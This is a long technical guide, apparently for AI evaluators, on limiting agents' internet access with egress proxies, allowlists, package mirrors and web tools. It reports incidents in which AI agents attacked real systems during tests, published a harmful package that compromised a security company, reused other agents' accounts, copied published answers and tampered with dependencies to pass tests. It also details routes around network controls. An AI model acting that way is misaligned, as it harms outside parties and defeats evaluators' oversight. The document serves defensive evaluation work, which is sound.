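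AISI could check its 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading. Anthropic had a far larger collection and had to rely on an automated search, which missed at least one incident. Some of AISI's agents used accounts that earlier agents had left for them, so the runs were not all independent, and one agent's misbehaviour could make another's more likely.

Anthropic later tested its models in a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The rate therefore varies greatly between models and can be very high when a task has no permitted solution. These figures don't estimate real-world risk, because the software running the simulation actively pushed the models towards bad behaviour. AISI's 8.2% is best read as the result for one mix of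 models on two hard exercises, and Anthropic's earlier figure as the number of serious cases it found in a large archive.

### Was it the set-up or the model?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.) It reasoned that Claude had been following instructions under a false belief. Anthropic had asked Claude to capture a flag and told it that it had no internet access, so Claude could reasonably assume that whatever it found was part of the simulation. The agents did not break out of anything, and Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

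Opus 4.7 had identified the company as real, so the false belief does not explain its behaviour. For the September assessment, Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of its run with small changes. Without those changes, the agent acted against the real site in about 69% of replays. Adding a record showing the company had existed for years barely changed this rate. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. The agent seems to have treated access as permitted, and it almost never checked.

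Mythos 5 mostly described the internet as simulated, but its judgement was suspiciously one-sided. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly made that judgement after only about 1% of its actions. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger evidence made it much more likely to say that the target might be real, but no less likely to publish. It abandoned its original route only when the researchers inserted an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet.

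The research model's decision to stop was the most encouraging part of the July account, but in replays from the moment it recognised the real company, it stopped within 10 actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later, but the original outcome looks lucky. Another result supports the operational explanation. When the researchers gave the model a command for ending an impossible task, it gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target had shut down. A working way to exit might have prevented the third incident and probably would have prevented the fourth, in which the agent repeatedly tried to leave.

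AISI had not told the agents in its tests that the internet was closed. In the reasoning that AISI published, a Mythos 5 agent wrote that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It still appears to have treated the project's developers as part of the scenario. An agent can make this kind of mistake without a misleading prompt, though such a prompt can make it easier.

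Anthropic has changed its position. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributes the incidents to both a failure of operational security and problems with the models. In September, the company added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. The revised view fits the evidence better, although most of that evidence is Anthropic's analysis of its own models. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

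The agents could reach real systems because of how the tests were set up, but they carried on because of how the models behaved. An evaluator can control the connection before a test begins, but can't be sure how a new model will behave, which is often what the test is meant to find out. Models don't always follow instructions about scope, just as they don't always follow instructions not to look up answers. When Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction given at the start would have been hundreds of turns old by the time it mattered.

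## How does a narrow allowlist work, and what does it still let through?

An evaluator who can't be sure that an agent will stay in scope can still control which of its requests leave the sandbox. The simplest option is to block them all. If a task needs something from outside, an allowlist of a few hosts lets the agent fetch it without opening the rest of the internet. METR explains in unusual detail how Hawk does this, including which programs stop working.

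### One request, step by step

Suppose that the date-sorting program has to get its public holidays from a live web service at `holidays.example.org`, an invented address. On Hawk, the evaluator would name that host in the configuration of the run:

```yaml
isolation:
  level: strict
  allow_domains: [holidays.example.org]
```

Hawk then runs an egress proxy for each test item, outside the sandbox. If the agent runs a command to download the holidays for 2026, roughly the following happens:

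1. The download program reads its network settings, which Hawk has filled in, and sends the request to the proxy. It gives the proxy the host's name, so it doesn't have to look up the numerical address itself.
2. The proxy checks the name against the list and refuses the request if the name isn't there.
3. The proxy decrypts the request. Encryption normally hides a web request from every machine between the program and the site. Hawk therefore tells programs in the sandbox to trust certificates (digital proofs of a site's identity) that the proxy issues, so they encrypt their requests for the proxy instead of for the site.
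4. The proxy checks the method, the word at the start of a request that states its purpose. GET asks for a page or file, for example, while POST submits data. If the evaluator has written rules about the path, which is the part of a web address after the host name, the proxy checks that too.
5. The proxy looks up the host's numerical address and refuses to connect if the address belongs to a private network.
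6. The proxy opens its own encrypted connection to the site, checks the site's certificate, forwards the request and returns the reply.
7. The proxy logs the method, host, path and status code, along with the rule that permitted the request.

Before matching a request's path against the allowlist, the proxy rewrites the path in a standard form. It also removes headers (extra lines of information in a request) that some sites use in place of the request's actual method, path or host. Otherwise, the proxy might approve one request and the site might act on a different one.

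METR warns that the log can lose records and that it includes refused requests only up to a limit. The proxy still enforces the rules when the log is incomplete. The log is separate from the run's ordinary logs, so an evaluator may have to ask the platform's operator for it.

If the operator has turned the proxy off, the same `allow_domains` line allows every kind of request to the listed host. An evaluator who opens the whole internet with `allow_domains: ["*"]` usually gets no proxy either, so request methods aren't limited and requests aren't recorded.

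### Exact names and second hosts

At the `strict` level, Hawk accepts only exact host names, so an entry for `hf.co`, a short name for Hugging Face, does not cover `us.aws.cdn.hf.co`. A download from Hugging Face needs both that host and `cas-server.xethub.hf.co`. Large sites often keep their files on different servers from their pages, so if an evaluator lists only the main site, the agent may be able to open a page but not download the file it links to.

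A wildcard such as `*.example.com` avoids this problem by covering every name under a domain. Vercel supports wildcards in its sandboxes and recommends them for services that deliver files through large shared networks of servers. But a wildcard also admits hosts the evaluator doesn't know about. Some hosting companies give each customer a name under a shared domain, so a wildcard for that domain would admit every customer's site.

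Ready-made lists are convenient for a similar reason and have a similar drawback. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has no internet access by default while it works on a task in the cloud. A user who turns access on can choose a preset list, which OpenAI provides because finding the right domains can take trial and error. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the full list of about 70 domains, including github.com, google.com and microsoft.com. This allowlist is hardly narrow, since anyone can publish material on GitHub.

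### Why the proxy checks the address as well

Whoever controls a host name decides which IP address it points to. A permitted name could therefore lead to a machine inside the evaluator's network, which the proxy may be able to reach even though the sandbox can't. Hawk's proxy refuses to connect to private addresses, its own machine, or the special addresses where cloud companies provide information about a machine and sometimes its credentials.

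Anthropic includes a similar check in Claude Code, its coding agent, which can run shell commands in a sandbox on a developer's computer. Claude Code's proxy refuses to connect to a permitted name that resolves only to local addresses, such as those of the developer's machine. It allows connections to a company's internal servers if their names are on the list, which makes sense for a developer who works with those servers. An evaluator would usually want Hawk's stricter rule. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code connected to whatever address a permitted name pointed to.

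### Limits on methods and paths

For hosts in `allow_domains`, Hawk's proxy permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which are meant for reading, and each can carry at most one byte of data. OpenAI offers the same three-method limit as an option for Codex. Hawk makes an exception for GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, because copying a code repository from them requires a POST request. The proxy allows the requests needed to copy a repository and blocks those that would upload changes.

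An evaluator can be more precise by writing rules for individual requests. This configuration would restrict the agent to one part of the holiday service:

```yaml
isolation:
  level: strict
  allow_requests:
    - host: holidays.example.org
      methods: [GET]
      paths: ["/v1/holidays/*"]
```

Hawk applies the first of these rules that matches a request, and checks `allow_domains` only if none match. The evaluator should therefore not also list the host in `allow_domains`, because that broader entry would let through GET requests for paths the rules don't cover.

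Path rules are most useful on sites that host many people's material. In METR's example, a rule for github.com lets the agent copy only one organisation's repositories. Docker's *Organization network access policies* describes rules that can also match the query, the part of a web address that often contains search terms or options. A company can therefore permit some functions of a web service and block others.

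### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

Some hosts require a key, for example to download a restricted model. If the key is in the sandbox, the agent can read it or send it elsewhere. On Hawk, the evaluator can attach the key to a rule instead. The proxy then adds it to each encrypted request that the rule allows, so the agent gets the file without holding the key. Docker describes the same arrangement for its sandboxes, where the proxy reads the key from the host machine.

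Claude Code can give programs in the sandbox a placeholder instead of a real key, and the proxy swaps in the real key when a request leaves. To do this, the proxy must decrypt the traffic, which it does only if the user turns on an experimental setting. Without that setting, the site receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the real key stays secret.

Hiding a key from the agent does not limit what the agent can do with it. Every request that the rule allows carries the key's full authority, so the rule should name as few paths as possible. Narrow paths also help keep the key hidden. According to METR, some pages repeat a request's headers in their reply, so the agent can read the key if the rule covers such a page.

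The agent may also use a key it found elsewhere. Hawk's proxy replaces a key only if the key is in the usual header, so the evaluator controls which paths the agent can use but not necessarily which account. A path rule alone would not have stopped the agents in AISI's July tests from reusing each other's accounts on a permitted site.

### Filtering by address, by name or by whole request

Filters differ in how much of a connection they can inspect. Encryption hides most of a request from a filter that doesn't decrypt it.

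| What the filter checks | What it can see in encrypted traffic | What it misses | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Address | The numerical address and port | Which of several sites at that address the agent is using, and everything in the request | Hawk's address ranges |
| Host name | The name that the program gives when it connects | The method, path and content | Vercel's firewall; Claude Code's proxy by default |
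| Whole request | The method, path, headers and content, after decryption | The meaning of anything the agent encoded before sending it | Hawk's proxy for named hosts |

Filtering by IP address is the least precise method because a handful of addresses can serve thousands of sites, as Vercel points out. Hawk permits address ranges only in certain sandboxes, and each range can cover at most 256 addresses on one port. METR cautions that if a machine in the range relays traffic for other sites, the agent can reach those sites too.

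Vercel's firewall reads the host name that a program sends before encryption begins. Claude Code's proxy gets the name from a program's connection request. In both cases the name comes from the sandbox, where the agent may control what programs send. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may therefore be able to reach hosts that are not on the list. It recommends a decrypting proxy for anyone who needs a stronger guarantee.

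A filter on host names also can't distinguish downloads from uploads. Because of this and the weakness Anthropic describes, a filter that inspects whole requests seems better for testing a capable agent, provided the task's software works with it.

### Programs that don't work through a proxy

Programs can use Hawk's proxy only if they read the settings that direct them to it. METR says that Java programs and ssh, a tool for controlling remote machines, ignore these settings and can't reach any named host. Browsers can't open encrypted sites because they keep their own lists of trusted certificates and reject the proxy's certificate. Alpine, a small Linux system often used in containers, comes with a version of the download tool wget that can't fetch encrypted pages through the proxy either.

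Other programs read the settings but need something the proxy doesn't support. The proxy handles ordinary web requests but not WebSockets, which many sites use for live updates, and it can't reach hosts that have only an IPv6 address. Programs that accept only a particular certificate from a site will reject the proxy's substitute.

Claude Code has similar problems with ssh and most database programs. The basic filter in Docker's sandboxes blocks all outside connections that don't use web protocols. Vercel says it built a firewall that reads host names because a web proxy would break databases such as Postgres. For one of Hawk's virtual machine types, METR uses a relay inside the machine that sends connections to the proxy even if a program ignores the settings.

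These failures can distort a score, because an agent may spend many steps trying to repair a connection that can never work, and the evaluator may mistake this for a lack of skill. A short trial run with the task's tools can reveal the problem before the real test. If a task relies on a database outside the sandbox, putting a copy in a neighbouring container may be easier than getting the connection through the proxy.

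One badly behaved agent could also disrupt other evaluations. All outside traffic from a Hawk installation comes from one public address, so a site that blocks the address because of that agent could cut off every other agent on the installation.

### Who should own the list?

Hawk lets either the task's author or the person running the evaluation control the allowlist. The author knows which hosts the task needs, while the person running the evaluation knows which model will attempt the task and with what safeguards, and is responsible if something goes wrong.

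At `standard`, the allowlist is in the task's files, in a format that comes from the UK AI Security Institute's plugin *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect*. At `strict`, according to METR, the run's allowlist replaces the task's.

The `strict` arrangement is safer because evaluators can reuse a task on new models. If the task's files grant access, an old judgement about the risk, like the one AISI was slow to revisit, applies to every new model unless somebody edits the files. Putting the list in the run's configuration gives the evaluator a chance to reconsider, although people can copy old configurations too.

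But the evaluator may not know what the task needs. If the run's list omits a host that the task's author had included, Hawk drops that host without an error, and the only sign is that connections fail during the test. It is sensible for the author to state which hosts the task needs and why, and for the evaluator to approve or refuse each one.

By default, Claude Code combines some allowlists from different sources, so a developer can add hosts to those an administrator has permitted. The combined list can therefore be broader than the administrator intended. To prevent this, Anthropic provides a setting that makes only the administrator's list apply. Similarly, when a Docker organisation policy is enforced, sandboxes can reach only the destinations that the organisation's rules permit.

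Claude Code also has a mode in which the model names the extra hosts a command needs, and a separate model reviews the request. This may suit a developer who doesn't want constant interruptions, but in an evaluation it would let the agent under test request its own exceptions. Anthropic's lock disables this mode as well.

The list's owner also has to test that the software applies it. An early version of Anthropic's sandbox software could leave the network open if the list was empty. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes the bug, which a later version of the software fixed.

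### What a permitted request can still do

Even a correctly enforced allowlist controls only which hosts the agent contacts and, with a proxy like Hawk's, what kinds of requests it sends them. The agent could still cause harm through a host on the list.

An agent restricted to certain HTTP methods can still send data out. METR points out that the restriction does not limit what the agent writes into a request's path, query or headers. The risk is greater on sites where anyone can read what others upload, such as package registries and code-hosting sites. Anthropic and Docker both warn that allowing broad domains can let an agent send data out.

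OpenAI gives an example of how this could happen without the agent intending it. A user asks Codex to fix a bug, and the bug report contains a command planted by an attacker. The agent runs the command, which sends the description of the latest code change to the attacker's server. A narrow allowlist would block that request because the attacker's server isn't on it, but it would not help if the attacker could collect the data from a permitted site.

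GET requests are meant only to read data, but this is a convention, and a site can also change something on its server when it receives one. In its BrowseComp runs, Anthropic noticed that agents' searches had left permanent pages on online shops. An agent limited to GET requests could still have created those pages.

Blocking only the harmful request is difficult because a test's designers have to know in advance which request that is. In *ClawBench* (2026), agents carry out everyday tasks on live public websites, and the test blocks the final, irreversible request, such as the one that would complete a purchase. The test is realistic because agents use the live service up to that point. Its designers caution against extending the method to tasks that could create real obligations or uncontrolled side effects.

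Finally, a permitted service can itself connect to other sites. In *ScrapeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect websites' rules on automated access, GPT-5.2 retrieved the content of 409 of 1,895 sites (21.6%) through outside services that fetch a page and pass it on. The agents were allowed to contact the sites directly, so they were not bypassing an allowlist. But if an evaluator put such a service on an allowlist, an agent could use it to read much of the public web, even though every connection from the sandbox would go to a permitted host.

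Many ordinary sites can also forward messages or run code for their users, so an evaluator has to consider everything a host will do for a visitor, not just the function the task needs. The invented holiday service is a good candidate for an allowlist because it does very little. GitHub is a poor one unless path rules restrict access to a few repositories.

### When designers choose a blocklist instead

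For some tasks, nobody can list the necessary hosts in advance. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch. An agent might need documentation, datasets or background reading from almost anywhere, so the rules let it browse the internet. Each paper had a blocklist of sources the agent must not use, including the original authors' code and any other replications online.

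PaperBench's rules did not require a network block. Instead, Starace and colleagues used a program to search the agents' logs for addresses on the blocklist, and people reviewed the matches. They found that agents had used a forbidden source in 10 of 646 runs, or about 1.5%, and scored those runs zero. The true figure could be higher, because the search could not find copies of the code at unlisted addresses.

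*ResearchGym* (2026) shows how long a blocklist can become. For five tasks based on papers from 2025, its designers blocked 160 web addresses, an average of 32 for each paper. These included code repositories, conference sites, project pages and mirror sites with copies of the papers. The designers also limited web searches to material from before October 2024, which can exclude copies missing from the blocklist as long as the search service has the right dates.

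Blocklists like these can reduce copying when a task needs the open web. They offer almost no protection to outsiders, because the agent can still contact every system that the list doesn't name. A list of places to find the answers would not have included any of the organisations whose systems agents entered in 2026.

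## Why does installing a package count as internet access?

PaperBench left the web open because nobody could predict what its agents would need to read. Other evaluators, including AISI in its July tests and CAISI on SWE-bench Verified, opened it because agents have to install software. Installing a package takes only one short command, but it requires the sandbox to contact a package registry, a public service that stores software packages and lets developers publish them. The registry for Python is PyPI.

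### What one install command does

Suppose the agent repairing the date-sorting program wants a library of public holidays called `holidaylib` (an invented name). It runs `pip install holidaylib`. pip is Python's standard installer, and according to the pip documentation it then does roughly the following:

1. pip asks PyPI's index, at pypi.org, for the page about `holidaylib`. The page lists the files that the library's developers have released, and each file name includes a version number.
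2. pip chooses one file. The command doesn't specify a version, so pip takes the latest stable one.
3. pip downloads that file, normally from a second host, files.pythonhosted.org.
4. pip reads the file's description of its dependencies, the other packages that the library needs. It repeats the first three steps for each dependency, and sometimes goes back and picks a different file.
5. If a package comes only as source code, pip has to build it, which can run code from the package. Sometimes pip has to do this just to find out what the dependencies are.
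6. pip puts the files in place, dependencies first, and removes any older versions that they replace.

The second host, files.pythonhosted.org, is easy to overlook. A sample PyPI record from PyPA, the group that maintains Python's packaging tools, gives a download address on that host. An install therefore needs more than one host on the allowlist, as a download from Hugging Face does, and METR's example for Python packages includes both hosts.

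All these requests are egress. Even when an install fails because the package doesn't exist, it sends PyPI a name the agent chose, since the index page's address contains that name.

### Code from strangers

The pip documentation's *Secure installs* page states that, by default, pip does nothing to protect against remote tampering and runs arbitrary code from the packages it installs. An agent that asks for one library may run code from many developers, most of whom the evaluator has never heard of.

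A human programmer might notice an odd package name. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) argues that coding agents remove this check because they follow the install instructions in a project's documentation without questioning names, sources or versions. In one example, an agent installed `tdqm`, a misspelt imitation of the popular package `tqdm`, unprompted. When asked later whether it had verified the package, it described in full the checks it had skipped. Evaluators should therefore read the logs to find out what an agent installed, instead of asking the agent.

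Agents also request packages that don't exist. *YUL* (2026), which describes a tool for checking the dependencies that coding agents declare, gives the example of `numpyfast`, a plausible name that isn't on PyPI. An attacker could register such a name and publish harmful code under it.

In an evaluation, a harmful package would typically run with the agent's permissions. It could read or change the task's files and use any connection the sandbox has. Good host isolation would protect the evaluator's other systems, but the run's result could still be worthless.

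### New versions, and the answers inside them

Because pip picks the latest compatible version, the same command can install different software in March and in June. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) calls this "dependency version drift" and describes it as a major difficulty in setting up old projects. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) lists nine tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, that its developers had to repair for this reason. Such changes can break a task's build or tests, so an agent may fail a task it could have solved a few months earlier.

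Laguna's developers also ran into package registries' rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can make in a given time. When an evaluator runs hundreds of agents at once, an install may fail only because other agents are installing packages at the same time.

When a task reuses an old bug in a public library, a newer release may contain the fix. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes an agent that had to fix an old copy of the testing tool pytest. It installed pytest 5.4.3 and looked for the fix in the source code. In another task, the agent listed the released versions of the documentation tool Sphinx, expecting a later one to contain the fix. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that agents also used pip during training to download a package's source code. A blocklist that named only GitHub would not have stopped any of these requests.

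In some tasks, the entire answer is a published release. *SWE-Chain* (2026) tests whether agents can upgrade packages through a series of successive releases. One of its specifications describes the changes in pytest 8.2.1, which anyone with access to PyPI can install.

### Registries also accept uploads

Developers publish packages on PyPI through a separate host, upload.pypi.org, according to the web-service directory API Evangelist. An allowlist with the exact names of the two download hosts therefore leaves out the upload host, but a wildcard covering everything under pypi.org would include it. A private registry may accept uploads and downloads at the same address. METR cautions that the network rules on one of Hawk's virtual machine types, Kata, don't stop an agent from uploading data to a package index on the allowlist.

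The second incident in Anthropic's July review shows that an upload can harm systems outside the evaluation. During a hacking exercise with an unintended internet connection, Mythos 5 published a harmful package on the real PyPI. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a scanner belonging to a security company that routinely installs Python packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into the company's systems.

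The agent believed that the upload was part of a simulation, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reports. Early in the run, however, it had reasoned that if the internet was real, publishing the package would be a real and unacceptable attack. In its later assessment, Anthropic said it was more concerned by the misalignment in this incident than in the others.

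The agent hadn't targeted the security company or even known that it existed. An evaluator can end an agent's direct attack on a system by stopping the run, but a published package keeps running on other people's machines until the registry removes it, and perhaps afterwards on machines that have already installed it.

### What each alternative changes

Evaluators can supply packages without opening the whole internet. The table compares five common arrangements.

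| Arrangement | Package requests during the test | Versions from run to run | Releases newer than the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Packages built into the image | None | Fixed while evaluators reuse the same image | Absent unless the image contains them |
| Local folder of pinned files | None leave the sandbox | Fixed | Absent unless the folder contains them |
| Mirror frozen at a date | Only to the mirror | Fixed if the mirror keeps every file | Absent if the cut-off date is early enough |
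| Connected set-up, disconnected agent | None after set-up | May change if evaluators repeat the set-up | Absent unless set-up downloaded them |
| Read-only access to the registry | To the registry | May change at any time | Available |

### Packages built into the image

A container starts from an image, a saved copy of the files it needs. If the designers install the packages while building the image, the agent can use them in a sandbox with no network access. This is probably the best choice for the date-sorting task, which needs only Python and some test software.

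The main drawback is the work of building the images. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* notes that the developers of SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks, spent over 200 hours building environments by hand. Two versions of the same project can need different libraries, so one image per project may not be enough.

Designers also have to anticipate what a solution will need. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) uses an AI agent to build images and instructs it to include packages that the finished code may need even if the starting code doesn't. Correct work can fail if something is missing from the image. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a revision of a popular coding benchmark, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a test that could not run because the image lacked a program. The grading software counted the skipped test as a failure, and the researchers discarded the task.

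An image can also contain files the agent shouldn't have. *AuraForge* (2026), a project for training coding agents to write secure code, found that agents recovered the original version of the software they were working on from copies already installed in the sandbox, including some in the Python environment of the agent's own program. The project now removes installed copies, build leftovers and download caches. An evaluator who runs a complete agent program inside the sandbox should check that program's libraries as well as the task's.

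The finished image is also worth archiving. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) reviews research on Dockerfiles, the recipes for building images. When a recipe later fails or produces a different image, the most commonly documented cause is a change in something outside the recipe. The base image that a recipe starts from can also disappear from Docker's public library if nobody downloads it for a long time.

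### A folder of pinned files

To give the agent some choice of packages, a designer can put a folder of package files in the sandbox. The agent, or a script that the designer provides, then installs from it with a command such as:

```
python -m pip install --no-index --find-links=/packages \
  --require-hashes --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt
```

The first two options make pip ignore PyPI and look in the folder. `--require-hashes` makes pip check every file against a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, that the designer has recorded in `requirements.txt`. `--only-binary :all:` stops pip from installing packages that it would have to build from source. The agent can still run a package's code when it uses the library.

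This arrangement suits a test in which choosing a library is part of the task, or in which different solutions need different versions, but someone has to maintain the list. When checksum checking is on, pip requires an exact version (a "pin") and a checksum for every package, including indirect dependencies. The programmer Willison (2026) ran pip's new locking command on two tools, and it produced a 519-line file. Software can write such a list, but a person still has to decide when to change it.

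An install fails if the package isn't in the folder, or if the file there is for the wrong type of machine. A checksum shows only that a file is the one the designer recorded, so pip will still install a file that was already harmful when the designer recorded it. Pins without checksums give less protection when files come from a network because, according to the pip documentation, they depend on the download source being trustworthy.

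Pins also serve a different purpose in evaluations than in everyday programming. *YUL* treats pinning the numerical library NumPy to version 1.26.4 as a fault, because the latest version is 2.5.4. But an evaluator may want the old version because the task's code dates from the same period.

The agent can run pip without these options, so the sandbox still needs a network block. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, similarly notes that the model can see and remove proxy settings.

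### An internal mirror frozen at a date

An internal mirror is a registry that the evaluator runs and stocks with copies of public packages. It lets agents install from a much larger selection without contacting PyPI. It can also preserve packages that the public registry no longer has. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of security flaws in JavaScript packages, uses its own registry to keep the vulnerable and repaired versions along with their dependencies. For 37 published vulnerabilities, the vulnerable version was already gone from npm, the public JavaScript registry, when the researchers collected their data.

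Freezing the mirror at a date keeps out later releases. If developers released a bug fix on 20 March, the cut-off must be before that date to exclude it. In recent versions of pip, the `--uploaded-prior-to` option ignores packages uploaded after a chosen time. *whats new in pip 26.0* (ichard26, 2026) explains that this can recover a set of dependencies that used to work together.

The option is less dependable as a barrier because an agent can leave it out, so the mirror should enforce the date itself. pip also accepts a cut-off given as a number of days before the present. This helps developers avoid brand-new packages, but that cut-off moves forward every day. The filter also needs upload times, which a mirror may not provide. *How to Support Upload Date-Based Package Filtering for uv and pip* (Choy, 2026), a support article from the software company JFrog, describes this problem with the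 company's own mirror software.

The mirror has to replace PyPI as pip's package source. According to the pip documentation's *pip install* page, pip gives no priority to any of its sources and takes the best match by version number. If an evaluator adds a frozen mirror as an extra source and PyPI is still reachable, pip may fetch a newer version from PyPI. An attacker could also publish a package on PyPI under the same name as a private one, and pip might install the attacker's package instead.

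Many mirrors fetch a package from the public registry only when somebody first requests it, then keep a copy. The *X.js* registry fills up this way during the initial installation. This takes less storage than a complete copy of the registry, but it lets the agent send requests to a mirror that is connected to the internet. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents reached the internet through an internal package service that their sandboxes were allowed to use.

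A mirror therefore needs its own outbound limits. While collecting packages, it should be able to contact only the registry's download hosts, and it can go offline once it has everything the test needs. OpenAI says it has since built network controls so that one compromised supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet. A mirror that many sandboxes share should also refuse uploads from them, so that one agent can't leave files for another.

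### Connected set-up, disconnected agent

Evaluators can also allow ordinary downloads while they prepare the sandbox, then close the connection before the agent under test starts. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* builds its images this way. The agent that prepares the environment has internet access and can try out packages. It is told that the tests will run offline and which files the original work changed, but it isn't shown the finished code.

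The harness in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* sets network access separately for each phase, and the sandbox can reach only the model while the agent is working. Dan and colleagues added this restriction after a frontier model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it had passed. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks, about a third fewer.

Under this arrangement, the agent can't fetch a library if it discovers halfway through that it needs one. The designers should tell it that there is no network, so that it doesn't waste steps trying to install things. The arrangement fails if a program downloads something the first time it runs, so the *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks* instructions forbid any step that fetches files after the image is built.

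Closing the connection can lead agents to cheat in other ways. Dan and colleagues found that some agents, unable to download a fix, tampered with the stored dependencies instead. These changes didn't appear in the code the agents submitted. The harness now applies each submission to a fresh copy of the image and runs the tests there, so tampering outside the submitted code no longer affects the results.

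*AuraForge* blocks internet and package-manager access by command instead of at the network, so someone has to think of every command that can download a file. The agents in *Agent Lightning v1.0* used pip, two common download programs, and Python's own networking libraries. Its developers responded with a network policy that permits only named services.

### Read-only access to the registry

Allowing the registry's download hosts takes the least preparation. On Hawk, the evaluator can write:

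```yaml
isolation:
  allow_domains: [pypi.org, files.pythonhosted.org]
```

With Hawk's proxy on, the agent can install almost any public Python package, and the limits on request methods prevent it from publishing one. But strangers' code can still enter the sandbox, package names still leave it, and versions can change between runs. The proxy is a poor choice for a task based on an old bug in a public package, because the agent can install the fixed version.

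Allowing access to package registries makes more sense when the task requires newer releases. In *VulnBump* (2026), agents have to replace dependencies that have known security flaws while keeping the project's build and tests working, which would be hard without access to safer versions. *VulnBump* installs the project's existing dependencies beforehand and leaves the package registries reachable, with a cache in front of the main Java registry. It blocks GitHub and several sites that serve copies of GitHub files, to stop agents from finding the fix the project itself eventually adopted.

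Two of the projects need files from GitHub during set-up, so the designers exempted both projects from the network block. Their only remaining barrier is a rule in the web-fetching tool of Claude Code, one of the agents in the test. An ordinary shell command could still reach GitHub.

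## Why do browser and search tools count as internet access?

An agent may be able to read the web even if its sandbox has no connection, because a network block on the sandbox doesn't limit a search tool that runs somewhere else. Similarly, a rule in a web-fetching tool doesn't limit shell commands.

### Three places where a web tool can run

Some web tools run in the sandbox. If a test's designers install a browser there, the harness passes the model's instructions to it like any other command, and the browser requests the page itself. The sandbox's network rules apply to that request, so if the sandbox has no connection, the browser can open only local files.

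Other tools run in the harness. The model requests a page, the tool's code downloads it to the harness's machine, and the harness includes the text in the next model call. The harness usually has open internet access, so only the tool's own code or the network around the harness limits what the tool can reach. For example, Docker documents a fetch tool that has its own lists of permitted and blocked domains and can contact internal addresses only if the user allows it.

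Provider-executed tools run on the model provider's servers. Web search is the most familiar, but METR also lists code execution and remote connectors, which let the provider's servers use tools hosted elsewhere. The evaluator's machines send only the usual call to the model, so their network rules can't block the tools' own traffic.

| Where the tool runs | What contacts the website | Which limits apply |
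| --- | --- | --- |
| In the sandbox | A program in the sandbox, such as a browser | The sandbox's network rules |
| In the harness | The tool's code | Limits in that code, and any network rules for the harness |
| On the provider's servers | The provider, or another company it uses | Options in the model request, and the provider's own settings |

One product can use several of these arrangements. For example, companies can run Anthropic's desktop app with models hosted by other cloud providers. On Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, the search happens inside the model call. Amazon Bedrock has no search of its own, but a company can add a search tool that runs in the desktop app, outside the app's sandbox, according to Anthropic's *Web tools*. The sandbox's allowlist doesn't restrict searches in either case, although Anthropic applies it to page fetching.

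Where the fetching happens can also depend on the model. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many model providers, offers a page-fetching tool. According to OpenRouter's *WebFetchServerToolConfig*, the tool by default uses the model provider's own fetching service if there is one, and otherwise uses the company Exa. An evaluator who compares two models with this tool may therefore also be comparing two fetching services.

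### How web pages reach an offline sandbox

Consider the agent that repairs the date-sorting program, working in a sandbox with no network. If the evaluator has turned on Anthropic's web search, a run might go like this:

1. The harness calls the model with the task and a list of tools, which includes web search.
2. The model writes a search query. As Anthropic's *Web search tool* explains, Anthropic's own service runs the search and gives the model the results. This can happen several times within one call.
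3. The harness receives a reply that already contains the queries and results. It has had nothing to run.
4. The model requests a shell command that writes a corrected program, copied from a page it found. The harness runs this command in the sandbox.

The sandbox has sent nothing to the internet, but it now contains a published answer. Information can also leave by the same route. When the model reads a file in the sandbox, the harness sends its contents to the provider, and the model can include any of them in its next query.

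These tools are also harder for people to supervise. METR recommends that a person review tool calls live in high-risk runs, but when the provider runs the search, the reviewer normally sees the call only after the search has finished. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes one exception. If the model requests a search together with a tool that the harness runs, Anthropic waits to run the search until the harness returns the other tool's result.

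The logs also contain less, because Anthropic returns the address and title of each search result but encrypts the page's text. An evaluator can see which pages the model found but can read only the passages it cited, up to 150 characters each. Another setting can omit some searches from the reply, so an evaluator who plans to check for copied answers would want it off.

Evaluators may also enable tools they didn't intend to. In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, web search is on by default. Newer versions of the search tool let the model write code to filter the results, and Anthropic automatically provides an environment to run it. Turning on search can thus turn on code execution, unless the evaluator restricts the tool to direct calls.

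### How Hawk can refuse these tools

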